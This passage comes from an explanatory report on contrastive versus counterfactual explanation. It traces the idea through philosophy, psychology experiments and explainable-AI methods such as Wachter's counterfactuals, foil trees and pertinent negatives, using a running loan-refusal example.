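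In 1994 Eric Barnes argued that neither requirement is strict enough. Ylikoski illustrates the objection with Tarja Halonen, who won the Finnish presidential election on 6 February 2000. It would be strange to ask why she won rather than being depressed shortly afterwards, even though her victory and her not being depressed share a long history and may well have a common cause.

Barnes himself held that P and not-Q must be the outcomes of natural causal processes of the same type, such as deliberation, an electoral process or the story of a particular apple. An election and the development of a depression are processes of different types, so their outcomes do not form a contrast. Ylikoski thought this requirement was true but hardly clearer than Lipton's, because Barnes did not explain what makes two processes of the same type.

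The problem hardly arises for the lender's program. Refusal, referral and approval are all outcomes of one procedure applied to the same kind of input, so any of them can be the foil for any other.

### The many absences problem

People often explain an event by something that did not happen. In an example from Lavelle and colleagues, milk goes off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, and the milk would have kept if she had, but nobody would cite her failure as an explanation. The many absences problem is to say why a few absences explain an event while countless others do not.

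Counterfactual conditionals alone do not solve this problem, since the conditional about the Queen is as true as the one about Clover. Lewis accepted in a 2000 paper that all such absences are causes. He wrote that the absence of nerve gas from the air is helping to keep us alive, but that there are many reasons why it may be inappropriate to mention something true. Another approach requires an explanatory absence to be abnormal or unexpected. Lavelle and colleagues doubt that refinements of this kind will succeed. Expectations and responsibilities may fit Clover's omission, but they do not cover every absence that explains something.

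Their own solution relies on the foil and required changing the Difference Condition. Lipton's wording requires the cited cause to be present in the history of the fact. But when Daisy's houseplant dies because she did not water it, the watering is missing from that history and would have belonged to the history of the plant's survival. The amended condition therefore allows the event that makes the difference to belong to the history of either the fact or the foil.

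Lavelle and colleagues support the change by reversing contrasts. Suppose a strong swimmer runs into the sea to help someone in difficulty, while a weak swimmer stays on the beach. The strong swimmer's confidence in the water explains why that swimmer rather than the weak one went in, and the weak swimmer's lack of confidence explains why that swimmer stayed on the beach when the strong one went in. Both explanations rely on the same difference between the two people. Lavelle and colleagues therefore prefer to say that we explain a difference between outcomes by a difference between their histories, and they regard the choice of one outcome as "the fact" as rather arbitrary.

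In Daisy's case, the foil is the plant surviving in a house that she looks after without outside help. In that history, Daisy waters the plant and the Queen does not, so only Daisy's omission makes a difference. We can test the explanation by asking whether the foil would have occurred if the fact's history had been like the foil's. If the plant had a fatal disease, watering would not have saved it, so Daisy's omission does not explain its death.

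This moves part of the problem into the choice of foil. The Queen is left out of the explanation because we assume that Daisy looks after her own plants, and the rejected refinements tried to build this kind of expectation into the definition. But the foil makes the expectation easier to change, since a questioner can name an unusual alternative and receive a different answer.

Lavelle and colleagues also identify a limit to Lipton's preference for actual differences. Smith and Jones have two actual histories to compare, but a plant that died has only one, so we have to imagine a history in which it lived and decide where that history departs from the real one. Suppose Clover forgot the milk because a phone call about a job interview distracted her. We can imagine that she remembered the milk despite the call, or that the phone never rang. Lavelle and colleagues accept both resulting explanations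 and suggest that the phone call might be the better one. An incompatible foil of this kind therefore requires counterfactual reasoning, even if the answer cites something that actually happened or failed to happen.

### Whether Smith and Jones form a contrast at all

Ylikoski accepted what Lipton had said about surrogates and drew a stronger conclusion from it. If people mention Jones as a way of asking about Smith, the real question is why Smith has paresis rather than being free of it, like Jones. The real foil is then Smith's being free of paresis, not Jones's having it, and this foil is incompatible with the fact that Smith has paresis. Ylikoski claimed that every foil that seems compatible with the fact is actually incompatible with it, at least when the question can have an explanatory answer.

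Ylikoski's account ties contrastive explanation more closely to counterfactuals than Lipton's Difference Condition does. The simplest counterfactual theory of causal explanation holds that a cause explains an event if the event would not have happened without it. Ylikoski thought that such theories could not determine which background conditions to take for granted, and that a foil solves this problem, because whatever the fact and foil share in their histories becomes background. He also required a mechanism by which the cited cause leads to the fact rather than the foil. This addresses Lipton's problem of multiple differences, because a difference without such a mechanism does not explain the contrast.

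*Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* (2022), a blog post from the University of Turku, also places the contrast between an outcome and a counterfactual alternative at the conceptual core of explaining. It distinguishes this from a second type of contrast, which may be useful as a method but is not part of that core. In the post's example, someone's friend bought a house rather than not buying one because she had the money and saw the house as a good investment. If she had been poor, she would not have bought it. This conditional goes from a changed condition to a changed outcome, as a counterfactual explanation does, but it helps to answer a contrastive question.

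Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, agrees with Ylikoski that a foil must be incompatible with the fact but analyses the paresis case differently. Gijsbers treats "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" as two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it. Each question has its own contrast class with the same two alternatives, but a different alternative came true in each. We answer both by applying the same generalisation about syphilis and paresis to each man. Gijsbers calls such a pair a contrast of parallels.

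In an essay competition with one first prize, the best essay wins. This rule and the fact that Jones wrote a better essay than Smith explain why Jones won rather than Smith. Jones's victory and Smith's defeat don't need separate explanations.

The rarity of paresis is a problem for this analysis, as it was for Temple's. If Smith's syphilis does not explain why he contracted paresis, because most people with syphilis never do, then one of the two questions has no answer, yet the contrast between the men still seems well explained. Gijsbers believes that the syphilis does explain Smith's paresis, but for those who disagree he offers an amendment that requires a full answer to only one of the two questions, provided that this answer leaves room for an answer to the other. We could then explain why Jones did not contract paresis and leave Smith's case open. The amendment preserves the analysis,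 but anyone who accepts it also concedes Lipton's point that explaining a contrast can be easier than explaining each of its halves.

Gijsbers sides with Lipton against Temple on contrasts whose foils exclude the fact. Lipton prefers contemporary plays to older ones, which explains why he went to see *Jumpers* last night rather than *Candide*. It may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, since it gives no reason for going out at all. Gijsbers imagines someone who dislikes contemporary plays and loathes older ones. That person's preference would explain the choice between the two plays but not the visit to the theatre. The explanation works because someone who asks "Why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" lets the answerer assume that it was one of the two, while someone who asks only "Why *Jumpers*?" does not.

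Answers contain contrasts too. If someone asks why Adam rather than somebody else ate the apple, "because he was hungry" answers the question only if it means that he, rather than somebody else, was hungry. Saying that he was hungry rather than full does not help if everyone else was hungry too. Gijsbers therefore gives every explanation the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". Nora's explanation would be that the program refused her rather than referring her because she had missed three payments rather than one. This is close to saying that the program would have referred her if she had missed only one. But Gijsbers does not define "because" by a counterfactual conditional, and leaves the connection between the two contrasts to more specific theories.

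In 2017 Gijsbers set compatible foils aside and asked how contrastive explanations relate to explanations that name no foil. A full explanation of a fact would include everything that made a difference to it, and a contrastive explanation is the part of it that the foil picks out. Suppose you look out of a third-floor window and see a colleague falling past. Hearing that he was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier would help little, even though the laws of motion guarantee that he would then pass the third. You want to know why he is not safely inside the building. His jump from the roof is part of the answer, but so is whatever led him to jump, and the list of causes has no natural end.

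Gijsbers concluded that nobody ever gives a full explanation and that even most contrastive questions receive only partial answers. If both sides accept this, they disagree only about which answers should be called "explanations", which Gijsbers considered a merely verbal dispute.

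## Contrastive and counterfactual reasoning in psychology, 1986 to 2003

Philosophers asked what a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must contain, while psychologists studied how people arrive at their answers. Some psychologists came to see contrastive and counterfactual reasoning as two ways of thinking that suit different tasks.

Until the 1980s, the leading psychological models treated ordinary people as amateur scientists who look for whatever varies together with an effect. For example, when John laughs at a comedian, the cause seems to lie in John if nobody else laughs, and in the comedian if John laughs at no other comedian. But people's answers departed systematically from these models. In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed that people use both a counterfactual and a contrastive test, and that both tests identify an abnormal condition as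 the cause.

### Abnormal conditions

An example from Hart and Honoré shows how the tests work together. A train crashes. It would not have crashed if it had been slower, if it had carried a lighter load, or if a rail had not been bent. All three factors pass the counterfactual test. But if trains normally run at that speed and load without crashing, only the bent rail distinguishes this journey from normal ones. People therefore call the bent rail the cause and treat the speed and load as background.

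Hilton and Slugoski's model is close to Hesslow's pair of conditions, which provided no rule for deciding which cases are normal. In their model, people decide this from what they already know about how such events usually go. Their experiments included two stories with the same pattern of information. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda too, Ralph trips over almost every other partner, and he has almost always tripped over Linda in the past. In the other, Sally buys something at a supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there too, Sally buys something at almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always bought something there on earlier visits.

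A model that uses only this information yields no cause for either story, because the event happens whatever the person, partner, shop or occasion. Participants gave the same answer for Sally, saying that nothing was special about her, the supermarket or the occasion. But they thought there was something special about Ralph and Linda each, even when the two were apart.

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, attributed the difference to information missing from both stories, namely what other people do with other partners or in other shops. Participants supplied this information themselves, because they knew that most shoppers buy something and that dancers trip over each other only some of the time. Compared with ordinary dancers, Ralph and Linda are both clumsy, whereas Sally is an ordinary shopper.

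### The unspoken "rather than"

Hilton also argued that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than." Someone who asks why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan may want to know why it did so rather than defeat Japan by conventional means. The answer would then be the official justification, that the bomb saved hundreds of thousands of lives. But the person may instead want to know why the United States used the bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951, and the answer might then be that Japan had no allies able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The listener has to infer which contrast the speaker has in mind, and researchers were still studying this inference in 2026.

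Hilton calls the comparison with a contrast case "counterfactual reasoning", even when the contrast case actually happened, as with normal train journeys. In this report's terms, that comparison is contrastive.

The wording of a question can change which contrast people explain. People tend to explain a roommate's choice of chemistry by something about the roommate, but their own choice by something about chemistry. Ann McGill found in 1989 that this difference shrank considerably when the question singled out a person, as in "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?" The original difference may therefore have arisen partly because people were answering questions with different foils.

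In Hilton's model, an explanation should also follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation by being true, informative, relevant and clear. An explanation can therefore get worse without becoming less true, and Hilton tested this with a story about a hammer that strikes a watch and breaks it. The hammer blow seems a good explanation until we learn that it was part of a routine factory test. A fault in the glass then seems a better one. Participants who learned about the test rated the hammer blow as less informative, less relevant and a worse explanation, but they did not significantly lower their belief that it had broken the watch.

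In another story, a worker blames his factory for his lung cancer. This time, participants became less confident that the factory had caused the cancer after learning that the worker smokes heavily and that lung cancer runs in his family, because the new information suggested a rival cause. In the watch story, the new information only changed what the broken watch was being compared with.

This distinction matters when people decide what to change. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after launching in cold weather, which had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The cold explains why it exploded on that launch rather than on earlier ones. The seals' faulty design does not explain this contrast, but Hilton points out that people may still want to redesign them to prevent another disaster. Similarly, Nora's savings do not explain why her outcome differed from Ben's,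 but she may still want to change them.

Cheng and Novick (1991) offered a rival account of how people separate causes from mere conditions. After considering explanations based on what is normal and on what is informative to the listener, they proposed a statistical model. In this model, the context determines a "focal set" of events, and people look for factors that vary with the effect within that set. In Hesslow's barn example, this rules out the oxygen as a cause. Cheng and Novick counted Hesslow's comparisons, and some of Hilton's, as versions of the same approach. Choosing a focal set serves largely the same purpose as choosing a foil, so the disagreement is mainly about why people choose one set of comparisons over another.

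### Two questions and the evidence each needs

In *Contrastive and Counterfactual Reasoning in Causal Judgment*, McGill and Klein (1993) separated the two kinds of thinking that Hilton and Slugoski had combined. In counterfactual reasoning, a person asks whether event Y would have occurred if a candidate cause X had not. In contrastive reasoning, the person compares the episode with background cases and notes what is distinctive about it.

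The two kinds of reasoning make different information relevant. Suppose Nora has the lender's past decisions but does not know its rule. If she suspects that her three missed payments led to the refusal, she can reason counterfactually by looking at applicants who had missed fewer. If the lender refused many of them too, it might well have refused her even without her third missed payment. To reason contrastively, she would start with applicants the lender did not refuse and look for what sets her apart from them.

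Ben's case is useful for both purposes because he missed fewer payments and was not refused. Other cases are useful for only one. A referred applicant with three missed payments and £12,000 in savings shows that three missed payments do not always distinguish refused applicants from the rest, but is not evidence of what happens to people who have missed fewer. A hypothetical refused applicant with only one missed payment would be relevant to the counterfactual question, but would not belong among the unrefused applicants with whom Nora contrasts herself.

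McGill and Klein ran two experiments to test when people use each kind of reasoning. The results suggest that people are more likely to think contrastively when nobody has identified a candidate cause, and may think counterfactually when someone asks them to evaluate one. This makes sense because people can't ask the counterfactual question until they have an X to remove, and a comparison can reveal one. For example, Nora could notice that she has missed more payments than Ben before she suspects that missed payments matter.

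The finding suggests that the form of a question affects how people tend to reason. "Why was I refused?" prompts people to look for differences, while "Was I refused because of my savings?" prompts them to imagine the case without the low savings. The finding does not show that people always contrast first and then test the result counterfactually.

### When the cause is not what people would change

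A separate line of research asked whether people pick the same factors when they explain an event as when they imagine how it could have been avoided. Some early evidence suggested that they do. Wells and Gavanski (1989) used a story in which a taxi driver refuses to take a couple, who then drive their own car off a collapsed bridge and die. When the taxi crossed the bridge safely, so that taking the couple would have saved them, participants rated the driver's refusal as more of a cause of the deaths than when the taxi went off the bridge too.

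But when N'gbala and Branscombe used the taxi story in 1995, participants tended to change the driver's decision in their "if only" thoughts and to see the collapsed bridge as the more important cause. So people can see a factor as more important causally because changing it would have prevented the outcome, yet still not consider it the main cause.

Mandel and Lehman found a similar separation in 1996 with a story about a car accident. Mr J drives home by an unusual route to enjoy the view. He brakes hard at a yellow light, although he could easily have gone through, and when he sets off again a drunk teenager rams his car. Mandel (2010) recounts in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* that most participants attributed the accident mainly to the drunk driver. Yet most imagined undoing it by changing something Mr J could have controlled, such as his route or his decision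 to stop.

Participants in that study had imagined themselves as one of the two drivers and tended to undo that driver's behaviour, so their changes may partly reflect the point of view they had adopted. In 2010 Mandel gave the story to 80 students as outside observers and asked them to rate three factors from 0 to 8. The reckless driving scored 6.24 as a cause, compared with 3.11 for Mr J's indecisive driving and 1.74 for his choice of route. The students' ratings of how controllable the three factors were did not differ significantly. For both drivers, causal ratings rose with ratings of how well the behaviour predicted future accidents, but not with ratings of control. Mandel did not ask the students to undo the accident, so the study confirms only what people regard as its cause.

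Mandel and Spellman write in *When Possibility Informs Reality* that people thinking about causes focus on what varies together with an outcome, while people thinking counterfactually focus on ways to prevent outcomes that are bad or uncommon. Drunk driving predicts accidents in general and taking a scenic route does not, even though Mr J would have avoided this accident by taking his usual route.

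Causal and counterfactual judgments differed even more sharply in a story with two killers. One assassin gives a criminal a slow-acting poison, and before it takes effect another runs the criminal's car off the road. Participants regarded the crash as the main cause of death and the poisoning as the second. When Mandel asked them to undo the death, the most common answer was to remove the victim's involvement in organised crime, though they did not consider that involvement a good causal explanation.

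Here the counterfactual test fails to identify the main cause. Without the crash, the poison would have killed the victim, and without the poison, he would still have died in the crash. If he had not led a life of crime, neither attempt on his life would have happened, but someone who asks why he died will probably want to hear about the crash.

An answer to "Why did this happen?" that says what would have prevented the event may be true and even useful, but it may name something that people do not regard as the cause. Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, repeats an example of Spellman's in which a motorist speeds for a while, slows down, and minutes later hits a child crossing the road. If the motorist had not sped earlier, the child would have crossed safely, but nobody considers the speeding a true cause of the accident.

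### Whether the form of the thought matters

In the same 2003 article, Mandel tested whether counterfactual thinking has any special influence on causal judgments. He ran three experiments in which students thought either about what someone could have done differently or about what that person had actually done. They then rated how much the person had caused the outcome, could have prevented it, was to blame for it and had control over it, and Mandel averaged the four ratings.

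The first experiment asked 192 students to recall a conflict of their own. Overall, the effects of the two kinds of thought did not reliably differ. Among the 69 students whose conflict had begun within the past month, the factual thoughts led to higher ratings. The second experiment, with 96 students, added a group given no instruction about what to think. When students judged another person, both kinds of thought raised the ratings above that group's, with no significant difference between the two. In the third, 160 students read a version of the car accident in which the other driver had suffered a stroke, and repeated their thought to themselves for at least 30 seconds. Mandel again found no reliable difference.

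He suggests that the two forms often convey nearly the same information. "If only I hadn't left work late, I would have avoided the accident" and "Given that I left work late, I was caught in the accident" both draw attention to the late departure. This fits with the earlier studies, because people's judgments depend on which factor a question leads them to think about, and a question about prevention may lead them to a different one. But the study found only that an average of four related ratings did not differ reliably, so smaller effects on causal judgments remain possible.

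### When both questions name the same event

In *Causal Selection and Counterfactual Reasoning*, Jiménez-Leal (2013) objected that Mandel's questions about the poisoned criminal did not match. The causal question was about the victim's death, but the counterfactual question was how the story could change "so that the outcome would have been different", which a participant could answer with a change that still left the victim dead.

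Jiménez-Leal therefore asked 72 students at the University of Warwick to list both causes and changes, and described the event in the same words for both. One group answered about "the outcome of the situation", another about the victim's death, and a third about his death from burns. The table shows how many in each group mentioned his life of crime and the crash.

| Event named in both questions | Life of crime as a cause | Life of crime as a change | Crash as a cause | Crash as a change |
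|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome of the situation | 63% | 54% | 70% | 63% |
| The victim's death | 75% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| His death from fatal burns | 33% | 13% | 75% | 83% |

In every group, students mentioned the victim's life of crime more often as a cause than as something to change, the reverse of Mandel's result. In a further experiment with 44 students, 46% listed it as a cause and 22% as a change. The more precise description of the outcome also had an effect. Preventing the crash is enough to prevent a death from burns, even if the poison then kills the victim, and few students given that description changed his life of crime. Specifying the outcome changed which alternatives counted as undoing it, much as naming a foil does.

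Jiménez-Leal concludes that causal and counterfactual reasoning can focus on different factors in some tasks, but that this does not show they are separate processes. Gerstenberg (2024) links the two more closely in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, arguing that people judge causes by changing something in a mental model of the world and simulating the consequences.

The failed replication weakens the evidence from the poisoning story. It does not directly test the car accident story, where participants blamed one driver but imagined the other behaving differently. Together, the experiments show that causes and preventable factors can differ, and that small changes in a question's wording can affect whether they do. They can't establish how often this happens in everyday life, because they mostly asked students about a few short stories or their own personal conflicts.

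## How both notions entered explainable AI, 2017 and 2018

Researchers brought both kinds of explanation into explainable AI in 2017 and 2018. Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed philosophy and psychology and adopted Lipton's question from them, "Why P rather than Q?" Wachter and colleagues started from European data protection law and proposed telling people the smallest change that would have altered a decision about them. Two other groups then published methods they called contrastive, but their methods work differently and produce different kinds of answer.

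Neither idea was entirely new to computing. An older rule-based program might explain that it recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and the country has a trade deficit. Wachter's group observes that this explanation amounts to two counterfactual conditionals. If inflation had been lower, or if there had been no deficit, the program would not have recommended the cut. They also credit Martens and Provost with an earlier method that finds words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as "adult". For contrastive explanation, Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey, who found that people often ask programs "Why not …?"

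### Miller's rule about two words

Miller reviewed more than 250 publications because he thought most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argued that the experts who understand a system best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps anyone else. His first main finding was that people ask for contrastive explanations.

Miller used "foil" for the outcome that a person expected instead of the actual one. Some authors had called this outcome "the counterfactual case", but Miller objected that in theories of causation "counterfactual" already referred to the hypothetical case in which the cause did not occur. He therefore kept the word for that meaning.

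If Nora was refused because she had missed three payments, the counterfactual is the case in which she had not missed three, while the foil is still her referral. A sentence such as "If you had £10,000 in savings, the program would have referred you" has the counterfactual in its first half and the foil in its second.

Miller does not always follow his own rule. Two paragraphs after stating it, he calls the foil "the counterfactual case", and he describes foils the same way in his list of main findings. He worked out the distinction formally in a separate paper on structural causal models.

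Miller's survey also sorts questions by the reasoning they require. To answer how-questions, we look for the causes whose removal would have prevented the event, and Miller groups what-if questions with them. Why-questions also require us to simulate events that did not happen. In this scheme, "What would have got me referred?" is closer to a how-question than to a why-question.

Miller drew practical advice from the philosophy. People often leave the foil unspoken, so a program has to ask for it or infer it, perhaps from what would normally have happened or from where the person is looking. It can't use "not P" as the foil, because Lipton had argued that explaining why P rather than not-P means giving all the causes of P. The foil also indicates which part of the system the person has misunderstood.

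He complained that existing programs often accepted contrastive questions but didn't give contrastive explanations, instead explaining the fact and the foil separately and in full. A lender could do the same to Nora by listing every reason for her refusal and everything a referral requires, leaving her to find the difference herself.

### The nearest change that alters a decision

Wachter and her co-authors wanted to explain automated decisions without describing how the software works. They thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation, and that any such right would cover only some decisions. They also thought the inner logic of complex software was very hard to explain to the public, and that companies had reasons to keep it secret. A counterfactual explanation avoids these problems by describing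 how the decision depends on facts about the person.

Wachter and colleagues took their philosophical model from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. They adapted this into the condition "If q were false, S would not believe p", and argued that q then explains S's belief. In their example, S thinks someone is trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, we can explain why a classifier refused a loan without knowing what makes people repay their debts. Wachter and colleagues cite Lipton's 1990 article in their footnotes, but did not base their definition on his fact and foil.

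To find the nearest change, they turn the training of a classifier around. During training, a program holds the examples fixed and adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs match the correct answers. Their method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data and x′ is an altered copy. The classifier's output for the copy is f(x′), and y′ is the target output. The squared difference between f(x′) and y′ is zero only when the copy reaches the target. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the copy differs from the original, so including it favors small changes. The number λ sets how much weight the target has against the distance. In practice, the program repeatedly searches for x′ and raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

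The distance has to put different features on one scale. The group suggests

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, found by measuring how far each person in the data lies from the median and taking the median of those distances. A large change in a feature that varies widely between people may therefore count as small.

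This gives a way to compare one missed payment with £8,000 in savings. Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's applicants is one missed payment and £4,000 in savings. Removing one of Nora's missed payments has a distance of 1 and adding £8,000 has a distance of 2, so removing the missed payment is the nearer change. If the deviation in savings were £16,000 instead, adding £8,000 would have a distance of 0.5 and be nearer. Other applicants therefore affect which change Nora hears about, even though the explanation compares her only with an altered copy of herself. The formula does not include how hard she would find it to save the money, although the group accepts that such considerations should influence the choice of distance.

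They tested the method on data about American law students. A small neural network predicted each student's first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their score in the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. Even this network had 941 internal weights. The group asked what would have to change for each student to get a predicted score of 0, which was the average. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a predicted score of −0.57. The answer depended on the distance formula:

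| Distance used | Grade-point average needed | Exam score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is useless, because no student has a grade-point average of 8.4. The formula counts one grade point the same as one exam point, although grades cover a much narrower range. The last answer is the easiest to put into words, because it changes only the exam score. If the student had scored 34.9 in the exam, the network would have predicted an average result. Minimising the sum of absolute differences tends to change only a few features, whereas minimising squared differences tends to spread small changes over many.

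The network had also learned a racial bias from the data. For a Black student with an exam score of 28.0, the nearest change was to score 33.5 and be white. No student could act on that, but it shows that the prediction depended on race. However, an explanation that omits race does not prove that race played no part, because explanations of the same network's predictions for white students left their race unchanged.

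This example bears on the second of the group's three aims: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering the next one. A person can also contest a decision because the data are wrong. If the explanation mentions three missed payments and Nora knows she missed only two, she can ask the lender to correct the record. The group defends changing one feature while holding the others fixed partly because a clerk's mistake about her payments would not affect her recorded savings. This defence is weaker when the aim is to alter the next decision, since a second job would raise both Nora's income and her savings. Advice about what to alter also helps only if the lender keeps using the same rule.

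The search resembles a known way of attacking classifiers, which looks for tiny changes to an image that make a classifier put it in a different class. Wachter's group calls such a change a counterfactual by another name. But these changes often alter many pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and the result may not resemble any real image. The group concluded that a counterfactual has to be realistic as well as close to the original, and that the method needed further research before anyone could rely on it for images.

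### From a foil class to a set of rules

Someone must choose the formula's target, y′. For a classifier with several classes, this is much like choosing a foil from the classes that the system did not give. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the choice of foil as far from trivial.

The foil class is the class the questioner asks about in place of the actual one. The program's own list of classes limits which foils the questioner can choose. Miller imagines a conversation in which a user asks an arthropod-classifying program why it labelled an animal a spider rather than an octopus, which also has eight legs. The program can answer only that its function is to classify arthropods.

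In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) built an explanation method around the foil class to make explanations shorter. Many existing methods rank every feature by its contribution to the output, then cut off the list at an arbitrary point. A feature might also have the same rank in the lists for the fact and the foil but opposite effects, so a reader comparing the lists could miss the difference. For example, missed payments could be the most important feature for both refusals and referrals.

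Their method uses a decision tree, a series of questions about features in which each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, where the tree gives its verdict. It works as follows:

1. The program notes the fact, which is the class the classifier gave, and takes the foil class from the user's question. If the user has not named one, it can use the second most likely class.
2. It collects or generates examples, asks the original classifier to label them, and gives more weight to those that resemble the case in question.
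3. It trains a tree to separate the foil class from all other classes.
4. It finds the fact-leaf, where the case in question ends up, and a foil-leaf, where the tree predicts the foil class. Van der Waa and his co-authors choose the foil-leaf with the fewest questions between it and the fact-leaf.
5. It discards the questions and answers that the two leaves share, combines any remaining rules about the same feature, and presents what is left as the explanation.

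For Nora, with referral as the foil class, the tree might first test whether an applicant's income is below £40,000. If it is, the tree tests whether the applicant has missed fewer than three payments. Those who have missed fewer than three go to a referral leaf. The rest go to a second referral leaf if they have at least £10,000 in savings, and to a non-referral leaf if they don't. Nora's income is below £40,000, but she has missed at least three payments and has less than £10,000 in savings, so she ends up in the non-referral leaf.

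The nearest foil-leaf is the one for people with enough savings, because only the savings question separates it from Nora's leaf. The explanation is therefore that a referral would have required savings of £10,000 or more. Ben's leaf is one question further away. If the tree had asked about savings before missed payments, Ben's leaf would have been nearer and the explanation would have been about missed payments. Both trees reproduce the lender's rule perfectly for referrals, so the explanation can depend on the order of the questions, even though that order doesn't matter to the lender.

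Discarding the conditions the leaves share follows the same idea as Lipton's Difference Condition. Nora's income of less than £40,000 is left out of the explanation because the foil-leaf requires it too. But Lipton compared actual histories, while this method compares two sets of conditions, and no real applicant has to meet the second set. The answers also read like counterfactual explanations. When a user asks why the program classified a flower as one species of iris rather than another, it replies that one measurement should have been smaller and another larger for the flower to belong to the other species. It gives the exact figures on request.

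Reversing the question can change the answer. To explain why Ben was referred rather than refused, the program would train a new tree to recognise refusals. Lavelle and her co-authors had said that a contrast and its reverse rely on the same difference, but two separately trained trees may rely on different ones.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method with four kinds of classifier on each of three datasets, which covered irises, diabetes and heart disease. Explanations contained 1.33 rules on average, although the heart disease data had 13 features. The trees' agreement with the classifiers averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For three of the four diabetes classifiers, the program sometimes found no difference between fact and foil, so it gave no explanation. They had not yet tested whether people found the explanations helpful, and they recognised that the nearest foil-leaf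 might cover only a few cases or classify them badly. They suggested favouring more accurate leaves, even if this made the explanations longer.

### Features that are present and features that are absent

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) call their method "contrastive", although it does not ask the user for a foil. Their answer to the plain question "why is input x classified in class y?" has two parts. Pertinent positives are a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the classification. Pertinent negatives are a minimal set of features that must stay absent, because adding them would change the classification.

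The terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" come from medicine and criminology. Suppose a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills or sputum. The symptoms present, which fit both flu and pneumonia, are pertinent positives. The missing chills and sputum are pertinent negatives, and they point to flu. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent positives are enough of the pen strokes for the classifier to recognise a 3 from them alone. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line missing from the top. Adding it would turn the digit into a 5.

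To find pertinent negatives, the program looks for an addition δ to the input x₀ that minimises

c·L + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term, L, rewards a change of class. It is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, both measured after the addition. Its minimum is −κ, which it reaches when another class leads by the chosen margin κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce typical inputs. Because it reproduces unusual inputs poorly, the term penalises additions that make the input unrealistic. The numbers c, β and γ weight the terms, and the group omits the last term when it has no good autoencoder.

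For pertinent positives, δ is the part of the input that the program keeps. The program tests δ on its own and reverses L, so that the original class must score higher than every other class.

Because the formula for pertinent negatives allows any other class, the method in effect determines the foil. The group applied it to invoices that a classifier had sorted into low, medium and high risk of fraud. For one medium-risk invoice, which could have moved in either direction, the program found that high risk was closer. It reported that the supplier was not on any list of forbidden parties, since being on one would have raised the risk. This helps someone who wonders why the invoice was not high-risk, but not a supplier who wants to know why it was not low-risk.

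Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge the explanations of 45 invoices. The experts accepted the pertinent positives in 90.3% of cases and the pertinent negatives in 94.7%. For two rival methods, the closest equivalent to pertinent positives was the set of features that counted most in favour of the classification, which the experts accepted in 88.2% and 86.6% of cases. The difference between the pertinent positives and the better rival is about one invoice. Neither rival method produced anything comparable to pertinent negatives, so the 94.7% acceptance rate shows that experts found them reasonable, but not that they were better than an alternative.

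Using the method also requires deciding which value of each feature counts as absence. Black pixels can fill this role for handwritten digits, but the choice is less obvious for loan applications. If zero means absence, Nora's pertinent positive is her three missed payments, because the program would refuse someone with three missed payments and no savings or income. Her pertinent negative is a further £8,000 in savings. One fewer missed payment would also have changed the outcome, but that is a deletion, and pertinent negatives allow only additions. If the lender had recorded on-time payments instead of missed ones, the same improvement would have counted as an addition.

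### What each method gives Nora

| Method | Who or what chooses the alternative outcome | What it returns | Result for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Whoever sets the target y′ | A new input close to the original | Her application with one missed payment fewer or £10,000 in savings, whichever is nearer |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | The user, or by default the second most likely class | Rules that separate the foil-leaf from the fact-leaf | "Savings of £10,000 or more", or "fewer than three missed payments" if the tree asks about savings first |
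| Dhurandhar and colleagues | The search, which accepts any other class | Features present and features absent | Three missed payments present, a further £8,000 in savings absent |

The papers' labels do not match their methods very well. Pertinent negatives state additions that would have changed the outcome, so they are counterfactual explanations in the sense used for Nora. The foil tree starts from a contrastive question but may answer it with Nora's savings, which the comparison with Ben rules out. The method labelled counterfactual requires a target, but one of the two labelled contrastive does not. Pertinent positives fit neither notion, because they state what was enough for the actual outcome without comparing it with anything.

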